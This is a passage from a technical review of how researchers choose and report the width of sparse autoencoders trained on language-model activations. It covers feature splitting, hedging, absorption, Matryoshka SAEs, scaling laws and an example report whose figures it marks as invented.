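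The Gibbs sampler is also hard to scale, because in each round it compares the fit with and without each feature for every item. With 93,000 features and a billion tokens, one round would take about 9 × 10¹³ comparisons.

### What happens when width is unlimited

One could also skip the prior, give an SAE far more latents than it needs, and expect training to use only some of them. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, analysed the best possible solution in that case. The loss is the average over data points of

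(squared reconstruction error) + 2λ × (sum of the latents),

where every direction has length 1, no latent is negative, and λ is the strength of the sparsity penalty.

If adding latents carries no penalty, this loss favours giving every data point its own direction. Suppose an activation, measured from the SAE's bias, is the sum of 3 units along one direction and 4 along a perpendicular one. The two latents add up to 7. The activation has length 5, so a new direction that points straight at it can rebuild it just as accurately with a single latent of 5. A new direction reduces the sum in the same way for any data point that uses two or more different directions. The theory therefore matches the feature splitting researchers observe in wider SAEs, but gives no reason for the splitting to stop at concepts a person would recognise.

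Splitting can stop earlier if several data points lie on one ray, a half-line starting at the bias, since a single direction then serves them all. Points close to the bias may need no direction. For a point at distance r on a ray, the best latent is r − λ, because shrinking it by λ saves more in penalty than it costs in error. If r is less than λ, the best latent is zero. The narrowest dictionary that reaches the optimum therefore depends on

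- the penalty λ, which decides how many points can go unrepresented,
- the bias, which for a very small λ is the point with the smallest total distance to the data,
- the number of rays from the bias that it takes to hit every remaining point.

Dorrell checked this with two-dimensional data in the shape of a cross. An SAE with 30 latents used only four, one for each arm, so in this case the data determined how many latents were used.

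Activations from a language model are unlikely to be so tidy. Suppose λ is 1 and two points lie at distance 10 from the bias, in directions 1° apart. If they share a direction that fits the first point perfectly, the second has a loss of 19.03, compared with 19.00 if it had its own direction. The ideal dictionary separates them even to reduce the loss by about 0.1%, so a little noise in the activations is enough to make it keep splitting directions. With a billion tokens in hundreds of dimensions, almost every token outside the λ-sized region around the bias would presumably need its own latent.

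The tiny gain also limits what the theorem means in practice, because a real SAE has a limited number of latents, and using them for other features will lower the loss more than separating two nearly identical tokens. Dorrell's result concerns the exact optimum under this penalty and doesn't cover the several kinds of SAE that fix L0 directly. It is best read as showing that, for ordinary data, the loss has no natural stopping point other than the one λ creates.

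### Counting the latents that survive

Many SAEs end training with dead latents, which never or hardly ever become active. In the cross example, we could delete these and treat the number left as the width determined by the data, since the four remaining latents were the four arms. For language models, there are three reasons to doubt that this works.

Training usually works against the pruning. Shi and colleagues describe a common remedy for dead latents, an extra loss term that trains them to reconstruct what the live ones miss. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) uses an implementation that counts a latent as dead after 1,000 tokens without being among the most active. A latent for something that occurs once in 10,000 tokens has a 90% chance of meeting that definition in any stretch of 1,000. The number of surviving latents therefore depends on the strength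 of the extra loss term and on how long a latent can be inactive before it counts as dead.

The count also depends on the definition of "alive". Baker and Li trained SAEs of width 2,048 on a small language model, keeping the 256 largest latents on each token. Over a million tokens, about 2,030 latents (99.3%) were active at least once, but only about 500 (a quarter) were active on more than 1.25% of tokens, a tenth of the average rate. When Baker and Li added a penalty on the squared size of the latents, almost all 2,048 exceeded the 1.25% threshold. The inferred width for the same language model could therefore be about 500 or about 2,000, depending on the threshold and the penalty.

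Shi and colleagues point out that the number of active latents measures how much of its dictionary an SAE uses, and that it takes separate evidence to show these latents are the model's own features.

Pruning would count as inferring the width if the same number of features survived when the researcher started from a much wider dictionary, as should happen for the cross. If more features survive as the starting width grows, the final width still depends on the researcher's choice.

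*SOSAE* (Modi, Lim and colleagues, 2025) builds the pruning into the loss. It multiplies the penalty on the ith unit by (1 + a)ⁱ, where a is a small positive number. Later units are penalised more heavily, so activity shifts to the earlier ones, and the program removes the unused units at the end. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this reduced the autoencoder from 400 units to 94, and a simple classifier using those 94 units recognised the digits as well as one using the best 400-unit competitor. On three sets of small colour images, the autoencoder kept between 23% and 32% of its units.

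Modi and colleagues describe the size as a trainable parameter, but it now depends on the choice of a. At a = 0.01, the penalty on the 400th unit is 53 times the penalty on the first, and at a = 0.02 it is about 2,700 times as large. The experiments also don't address SAE width, because these autoencoders compress images into fewer numbers than the images have pixels, whereas an SAE for a language model has many more latents than the activation has dimensions.

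### Replacing width with noise

Baker and Li tested a method that might make width matter less. A variational SAE gives each latent a normal distribution instead of a single value and samples from it during training. A second term in the loss pulls each distribution towards a standard normal. The noise limits how much information a latent can carry. For example, a latent can carry at most one bit if the differences it records between tokens have three times the variance of the noise. Two latents that represent nearly the same thing should then become indistinguishable. Baker and Li hoped that the SAE would therefore learn more general features, with the noise controlling how fine its distinctions are.

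The public implementations add no noise. They fix the variance at 1 and never draw a sample, so the extra term reduces to an ordinary penalty on the squared latents. After matching five details of the code, Baker and Li found no difference between this "variational" SAE and a standard one with that penalty, using 13 training runs of each.

The method failed with real sampling. The standard SAE reproduced 90% of the variance of the activations, and the sampled one at most 33%. Removing the term that pulls on the distributions recovered only 4% of the loss, so the sampling itself caused the failure. The gaps between latents just inside and just outside the top 256 are tiny compared with the noise, so the selection was close to random. Two passes over the same token shared only about 50 of their 256 latents, when chance alone would give 32.

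This is convincing evidence against adding noise before the selection, at least for a small model and one width. Other ways of combining the two ideas may work better. But even a successful variational SAE of this kind would not have inferred its width, which Baker and Li fixed at 2,048.

### Charging for width

An older proposal chooses the width by a criterion that makes wide dictionaries pay. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone else, and prefer the SAE that needs the fewest bits for a given reconstruction error. For each active latent, the sender has to state which one it is and how large it is. With width D and B bits per value, a token needs at most about

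L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits.

For an SAE with L0 = 65 and D = 25,000, trained on the language model GPT-2, the formula gives 1,405 bits at B = 7. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, with one latent active at a time. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, but it multiplies the 7 bits by log₂ D instead of adding them as the formula does. The correct figure is about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the ordinary SAE needs, but by a much smaller margin.

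Under the formula, doubling the width D adds one bit for each active latent, so the GPT-2 SAE should become twice as wide only if L0 falls from 65 to about 62 at the same error. The formula also gives a rule for splitting. Suppose two features A and B each occur on 10% of tokens. An SAE can have one latent for each, or three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together. The three-latent version always has a lower L0.

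| Tokens with both A and B | Bits with two latents | Bits with three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% (strongly related) | 0.94 | 0.69 |

A sparsity penalty would favour the split in both rows, but description length favours it only when the combination is common enough to justify its own latent.

On MNIST, Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs of different widths that had the same error on unseen digits. The narrow ones learned small fragments of digits, and the widest learned something close to whole digits. An SAE of intermediate width, whose latents looked like pen strokes, gave the shortest description. This result is encouraging for a dataset where a person can judge the answer by eye.

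The criterion needs care at very large widths. The formula gives only 37 bits per token for a dictionary with one direction for each of a billion training tokens, far fewer than 1,405. Counting the bits needed to send the dictionary itself, 5,376 per direction, rules it out. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave these bits out because their number doesn't grow with the data, which is true for a fixed width but not for one that grows with the number of tokens. Measuring the error on unseen data, as they did for the digits, is another safeguard.

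Description length therefore offers a principled way to choose width and L0 together, after training an SAE at each candidate setting. The researcher still has to choose how much error to tolerate, and a stricter tolerance will usually require a wider dictionary. This tolerance seems better to choose than an exponent because it has a meaning outside the SAE. The researcher can base it on how much error the language model can take before its predictions get worse, but has no similar way to set an exponent.

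### Merging redundant directions

*Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering* (Bhattacharya and Bhattacharya, 2026) comes closest to a full Bayesian answer. Like an SAE, factor analysis describes each observation as a weighted sum of directions, called factors, plus noise. The user supplies M candidate directions, and the model can set any entry of a direction to exactly zero. It also groups the directions by a CRP and makes the directions in each group identical, so the number of distinct directions is an estimate of the number of factors.

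In two simulations with 500 observations each, it recovered the true number where two established methods were less reliable.

| True factors | Model with merging | Multiplicative gamma process | Cumulative shrinkage process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 13 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 22 | 10 |

For the activity of 1,213 genes in 97 breast tumours, the posterior put nearly all its probability on eight factors, but only seven of them passed a check for coherence. Given how misspecified mixtures behave, this result from one dataset doesn't show that the number would stay at eight with more tumours. The paper also proves only that the model will not settle on too few factors. It conjectures that the model will not settle on too many, which is the guarantee that matters most for width.

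This model is still far from an SAE. The simulations had 5 and 10 factors in 50 and 100 dimensions, whereas the GPT-2 SAE has 25,000 directions in 768 dimensions. Every observation can use every factor, so the model has no equivalent of L0. Merging removes duplicates, whereas an SAE that has split a feature usually has several directions with related but different meanings. The user also still has to choose the upper limit M, although in these simulations the model stayed below it without being given the true number of factors.

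### Where the comparison with topic trees fails

*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) compares SAEs with LDA directly. The two have much in common, including a size that the user fixes, but LDA's topic proportions must sum to one. A document with more of one topic must therefore have less of the others, which Ghahramani and colleagues call a conservation constraint. hLDA also restricts each document to a single path through the topic tree. An SAE adds its latents together without such a constraint, so a latent for French and one for medicine can both be fully active on a French medical text.

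An extra topic therefore has to take words from existing topics, whereas an extra latent may either take over part of what an existing latent represents or explain something the SAE had missed. The width alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Topics and latents differ less at unlimited width, because each data point in Dorrell's ideal dictionary activates at most one latent, so the latents partition the data into rays.

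Standard training also yields no posterior. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that sparse coding, which SAEs approximate, finds the single most probable set of latents under a prior that favours sparsity and treats the latents as independent. Sparse coding gives no probabilities for other sets of latents or other widths, so the theorems on whether a posterior converges to the true number of groups don't apply. Training several SAEs from different starting points shows how much the results vary, but it doesn't produce a posterior either.

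This prior covers the latents but not their number, so adding a dead latent to any SAE does not change its loss. The best achievable loss on the training data therefore never gets worse as the width grows. A topic model has to learn a new topic's words from scratch. The marginal likelihood automatically penalizes this, but an SAE's training loss has no corresponding penalty.

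## Choosing and reporting a sparse autoencoder's width

Since training doesn't settle an SAE's width, the researcher has to choose one and give reasons for it. A defensible choice takes five steps:

1. State what the SAE is for.
2. Fix a range of widths before training, within the compute budget.
3. Train at several values of L0 for each width.
4. Check each SAE for signs of too few or too many latents.
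5. Compare the best candidates on the purpose itself, using several random seeds.

The choice of width starts with the SAE's purpose, which determines which errors matter. Replacing a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction requires low reconstruction error, which favours a wide SAE. Finding broad concepts requires a separate latent for each one, which a wide SAE may lack. Detecting a concept the researcher can already name may not require an SAE. Shi and colleagues review two large comparisons in which supervised methods, such as simple classifiers trained on labelled examples, generally detected named concepts better than SAE latents did.

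Researchers often give the width as an expansion factor, which is the number of latents divided by the activation's dimension. For GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations, a factor of 16 means 12,288 latents. In a range of widths, each should be two or four times the one before, because adding a few thousand latents to a wide SAE changes very little.

### Too few latents

An SAE with too few latents leaves some features out. If features tend to occur together, it also mixes parts of the missing ones into the latents it has. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) named this problem and traced it to the reconstruction error.

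In one of their examples, the SAE has a single latent and the data have two features, A and B, which are perpendicular directions of length 1. A occurs alone in 30% of inputs and with B in another 10%, and B never occurs without A. A latent that points exactly along A misses all of B, so the average squared error is 0.1. Tilting the latent about 17° towards B makes the reconstruction of A alone slightly worse but improves the reconstruction of A with B. The average error falls to 0.07, so training favours the mixture. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't fix this, because B occurs only when the latent is already active.

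Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in real language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. If the old latents contained parts of missing features, their directions should change as the new latents take over those parts. The hedging score is how far the old directions move along the new ones, minus their movement along random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, hedging was much worse at widths of 4,096 and below, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest width tested.

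In a separate test, they added a single latent to an SAE of width 8,192. The new latent learned to respond to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link those style sheets. We would expect this kind of overlap from hedging, since a style sheet is one of several things that "rel" can link. The test can help compare widths, but it can't identify a sufficient width, because no SAE passed it completely.

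### Adjusting L0 to the width

A width can look bad because the researcher trained the SAE at the wrong L0. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial data from 50 correlated features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with 50 latents recovered all the features when its L0 was 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. At an L0 of 18, many latents were correct, but others were mixtures.

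A researcher who chose an SAE by reconstruction error would have picked the wrong one. At an L0 of 5, the true directions gave an error of 4.88, while the mixed directions the SAE had learned gave 2.73.

They then trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the same data. The 25 most common features account for 7.6 active features per input, and the latents were cleanest when L0 was close to that number. Even then, the latents contained parts of the other 25 features, which had no latents of their own. Adjusting L0 could reduce this mixing but not make up for the missing latents. Comparing widths at a single L0 can also be unfair, since the best L0 was 7.6 for the narrow SAE and 11 for the full one.

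Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure, the average absolute cosine similarity between the directions of every pair of latents. Mixed latents share components, which makes their directions more similar. In the artificial data, the average was lowest at the correct L0 for both widths. The narrow SAE's latents were still mixed at that minimum, so the measure can help to choose L0 at a given width but doesn't show that the width is too small.

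They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. The average similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also performed best near that L0 on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks. Some of the curves were nearly flat over a wide range, so they recommend using average similarity mainly to rule out L0 values clearly too low. They found that many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which suggests that some published comparisons of widths used SAEs with too few active latents.

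### Too many latents

Extra latents cause three main problems. The first is *feature splitting*, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one. An SAE with few latents might have one for punctuation, while a wider SAE might have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Each narrow latent may be accurate, but a researcher looking for punctuation in general will no longer find a single latent for it.

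Splitting is not evidence that the model itself makes the finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data with exactly two true features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower sum of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary with two latents.

In *feature absorption*, a broad latent remains but stops responding to some of its cases. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the corresponding latent for female words no longer responded to it.

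The sparsity objective favors this gap. Suppose that 10% of tokens are female words, including 1% that are "Lily", and that one latent represents female words in general and another represents "Lily". If both activate on "Lily", they contribute an average of 0.11 active latents per token. If the "Lily" latent also represents femaleness and the general latent does not activate on "Lily", the average falls to 0.10 with the same reconstruction. The gap is easy to miss because the examples that activate the general latent most strongly are still female words.

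*Dead latents* count toward an SAE's width but contribute nothing to its reconstructions. An SAE with 65,536 latents, 13,000 of them dead, has an effective width of about 52,500. A high share of dead latents suggests that training could not use the full width, although poorly chosen starting directions could also cause it.

| Problem | More likely in | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Narrow SAEs | Add latents, continue training and see how far the old directions move |
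| Splitting | Wide SAEs | Count the latents that a classifier needs to detect one concept |
| Absorption | Wide SAEs | Look for labelled examples of a concept on which its latent is silent |
| Dead latents | Wide SAEs | Count the latents that stay inactive over a stated number of tokens |

One SAE can have all four problems. It may split a common concept into many latents while a rare concept still has none. Reducing the width to prevent absorption will usually make hedging worse, so a researcher may not find a width that avoids both.

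### Whether one width is correct

If SAEs found a fixed set of basic features, a wider SAE should keep the features of a narrower one and add those the narrower one missed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* with eight SAEs for GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents.

Their first method, called stitching, moves latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one. For each latent in the wider SAE, they found the most similar direction in the narrower one. If the cosine similarity was below 0.7, they treated the latent as new and added it. Otherwise, they replaced the similar latents in the narrower SAE with the wider SAE's versions.

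Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no similar latent in the smallest SAE. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, so they contained information that the smallest SAE had not captured.

The other 879 latents, or 57%, had a close match, compared with 94% when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width. Changing the width therefore seems to have changed the latents much more than random variation between training runs did. The number of new latents depends on the cut-off, which Leask and colleagues chose after looking at the data. For Gemma-2-2B they used 0.4 instead of 0.7.

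Their second method tests whether the latents of a wide SAE are basic units. They trained a smaller SAE to reconstruct the 49,152 directions of one SAE. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, used about four for each direction, and explained 55% of the variance in the directions. By comparison, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of another random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

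Many of the decompositions make sense to a reader. For example, a latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and astronomy, among others. Given such parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

The narrow SAEs were therefore incomplete, and many latents in the wide one were combinations. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a unique and complete dictionary of basic features, and advise trying several widths for each task. In their tests on eight datasets, the effect of width on how well a single latent detected a concept varied by dataset.

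The evidence is strong for ordinary SAEs on the two small models studied, but it doesn't show which units the models themselves use. As Shi and colleagues point out, the meta-SAE analyses only the SAE's weights. GPT-2 could have a real direction for Einstein even if four more general directions approximate it well.

### Training several widths at once

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several SAEs of increasing width. For Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues used nested widths of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 6,144 must do so, and so on. The loss adds up the errors at all five widths:

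loss = ‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₁₄₄‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₆₅₅₃₆‖²,

where x is the activation and each x̂ is the reconstruction from that many latents. There is also a small extra term to revive dead latents.

This penalizes absorption. Suppose the latent for female words is among the first 2,048 and the latent for "Lily" is number 20,000. If the general latent doesn't activate on "Lily", the reconstructions at the three smallest widths lose the information that the word is female, because none of them includes latent 20,000. Early latents therefore tend to represent broad concepts, and later latents more specific ones.

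The method does well on the problems it targets. The table compares it with an ordinary SAE of the same width, both with an L0 of 40.

| | Ordinary SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed to detect a word's first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train than an ordinary SAE. Widening ordinary SAEs often made their results worse on practical tasks, but the Matryoshka SAE's results mostly improved or stayed the same as its width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. A researcher who uses one can therefore worry less about choosing too large a total width.

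Some of the other reported gains are less certain. Matryoshka SAEs scored well on two tests of whether removing a concept's latents affects only that concept, but Shi and colleagues describe a later audit that recommends against both tests. On one of them, 11 of 35 trained SAEs ranked above one built from true features. The audit did not cover the absorption measure.

The method also makes hedging worse, since the inner levels are narrow SAEs. Chanin and colleagues reduced this by giving the inner levels less weight in the loss. In their best compromise, each level had 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest of five levels had about a third of the weight of the largest. This improved several scores but added another setting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also doesn't guarantee that the same features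 will recur between training runs or at different values of L0.

The user still chooses the number of nested widths and the size of each, much as an analyst chooses the number of levels in a topic tree. Bussmann and colleagues also tried three and ten nested widths. With three, the SAE preserved the language model's predictions better but had more absorption. With ten, it had slightly less absorption, but it preserved the predictions less well and its latents were less interpretable. They consider five a reasonable balance but don't think the exact number is critical. They also tried drawing the sizes at random during training, which gave similar or slightly worse results and still requires the user to choose the distribution of sizes.

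A Matryoshka SAE will therefore arrange features from broad to specific whether or not the language model does. A latent's presence among the first 2,048 is evidence that it helps reconstruct many activations, but not that the model has a level of 2,048 general concepts.

Another way to get several widths is to train one wide SAE and remove its less important latents, which avoids training a separate SAE for every width. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the importance of latents in ordinary SAEs follows a power law, so a small share of them accounts for much of the total importance. But removing latents won't restore a general punctuation latent if the wide SAE has split it into narrower ones.

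### Scaling laws and compute budgets

A scaling law predicts how the reconstruction error will fall as the width grows. For SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B, a larger model in the same family, Shi and colleagues report a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted:

share of variance unexplained = 0.186 + 2.708 × width^(−0.317).

| Width | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31% |
| 65,536 | 27% |
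| 262,144 | 24% |
| 1,048,576 | 22% |

Each step in the table multiplies the width by four, and the training compute by about four if the number of tokens stays the same. Moving from 65,536 to 262,144 latents would take about four times the compute to explain about three more percentage points of the variance. A researcher can fit such a curve to a few small SAEs to decide whether a larger one is worth training. But the constant 0.186 is an extrapolation, and improvement may not stop at exactly that level.

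This is a good basis for choosing a width when the purpose depends on accurate reconstruction. The slope can also show that extra latents are capturing structure in the activations. In another study that Shi and colleagues describe, doubling the width reduced the error by about 16% on GPT-2's activations, ignoring any constant term, but by only about 3% on random data of the same dimension.

For finding interpretable features, a scaling law is more useful as an upper limit on compute than as a guide to the best width. The predicted loss always falls as the SAE gets wider, and feature splitting and feature hedging can both reduce the training loss. In the 50-feature experiment, the SAE with the lower error had the wrong features.

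The budget also has to cover data and evaluation. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens appears only about 500 times in 500 million, a common amount of training data. A very wide SAE trained on that amount may do badly because there are too few examples to train its rare latents. Evaluation can be slow. Four widths, three values of L0 and three seeds make 36 SAEs. A standard set of tests takes about 110 minutes for an SAE with around 16,000 latents on one consumer graphics card, so testing all 36 would take about 66 hours at that rate.

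### Testing on the purpose

General scores can't replace testing an SAE on the task itself. On one automated interpretability test, SAEs whose directions stayed frozen at random values scored 0.87, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. A test that barely separates random directions from learned ones is unlikely to identify the best width.

Noise can also hide real differences. Shi and colleagues describe an audit that repeated several tests on the same SAE with different random seeds. The standard deviation ranged from 0.2% to 23% of the score, depending on the test. A difference between two single results has to be about 3.9 times the standard deviation to be reliable at the 95% level. For an SAE that scores 0.30, this is a difference of about 0.27 on the noisiest test and about 0.002 on the most precise one.

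Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026), in *Med-SegLens*, trained SAEs on models that outline tumours in brain scans. They chose an expansion factor of 16 and an L0 of 32. Smaller factors gave broader features that were harder to interpret, while larger ones encouraged feature splitting.

The comparison supports 16 as a compromise for finding features that a person can name. The SAEs were also useful for the paper's main purpose, since changing individual latents recovered performance in 70% of the cases where the original model had failed. This shows that the chosen width was sufficient, but not that it was the best.

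Their finding that SAEs for adult and childhood tumours share 58.9% of their latents is more likely to depend on width. They count two latents as shared if the cosine similarity is at least 0.8. If wider SAEs split features differently for the two groups, fewer latents would match. The percentage should therefore be reported with the width and the cut-off, and preferably with the same calculation at a second width.

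In the other paper, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on models that control robots. They made the SAE several times wider than the activation because most of the data come from patches of the camera image, and they wanted to leave enough latents for words and actions. This is a sensible argument against a very narrow SAE, but it gives no reason to stop at any particular width.

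Their tests of the latents are much stronger than their argument for the width. They named a latent, for example "the gripper closing next", only if the description was true almost every time the latent was active and the latent was active in at least a minimum share of the cases that fit the description. They then checked the names on robot runs they had not used to choose them. This procedure can catch both absorption, which would reduce the share of cases covered, and hedging, which could make a latent active in the wrong cases.

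They also set individual latents to high values while the robot was moving. In one robot model, this made the robot move in the named way on at least 92% of steps for 12 of 14 motion concepts, compared with at most 25% before. This is convincing evidence that those latents affect what the robot does. Repeating the procedure at half and twice the width, and counting the names that still hold on new runs, would test the width directly.

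### A worked report

A reader needs to know which findings would hold at a different width. A report should therefore give the chosen width, the other widths tried, the L0 at each, the number of training tokens and seeds, the share of dead latents and how the researcher defined them, and the cut-off for treating two latents as the same.

Suppose a researcher wants to flag medical text using GPT-2's activations. The following results are invented.

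| | 3,072 latents | 12,288 latents | 49,152 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion factor | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Best L0 | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| Dead latents | 1% | 3% | 18% |
| Runs with a general medical latent | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Medical documents that this latent detects | 81–84% | 91–93% | 68–75% |
| Runs with separate latents for drugs and diseases | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Runs with a latent for aspirin | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
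| Latents that respond mainly to medical text | 4–6 | 17–22 | 80–97 |

The report could then read:

"We chose a width of 12,288 latents because it detected more medical documents in a validation set than the other widths did at the same false-alarm rate. On a separate test set, the general medical latent detected 92% of medical documents. We trained three SAEs at each width on 500 million tokens, and chose L0 separately for each width on the validation set. We counted a latent as dead if it was inactive for 10 million tokens, and treated two latents as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7."

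"*Stable across widths:* every SAE had a general medical latent. Drugs and diseases had separate latents in all runs with 12,288 latents or more.

"The aspirin latent appeared only at a width of 49,152, and not in every run. At that width, the general latent also missed many documents about individual drugs, which had their own latents. The number of medical latents rose from about 5 to about 90 as we widened the SAE, so we do not interpret this count as the number of medical concepts in GPT-2."
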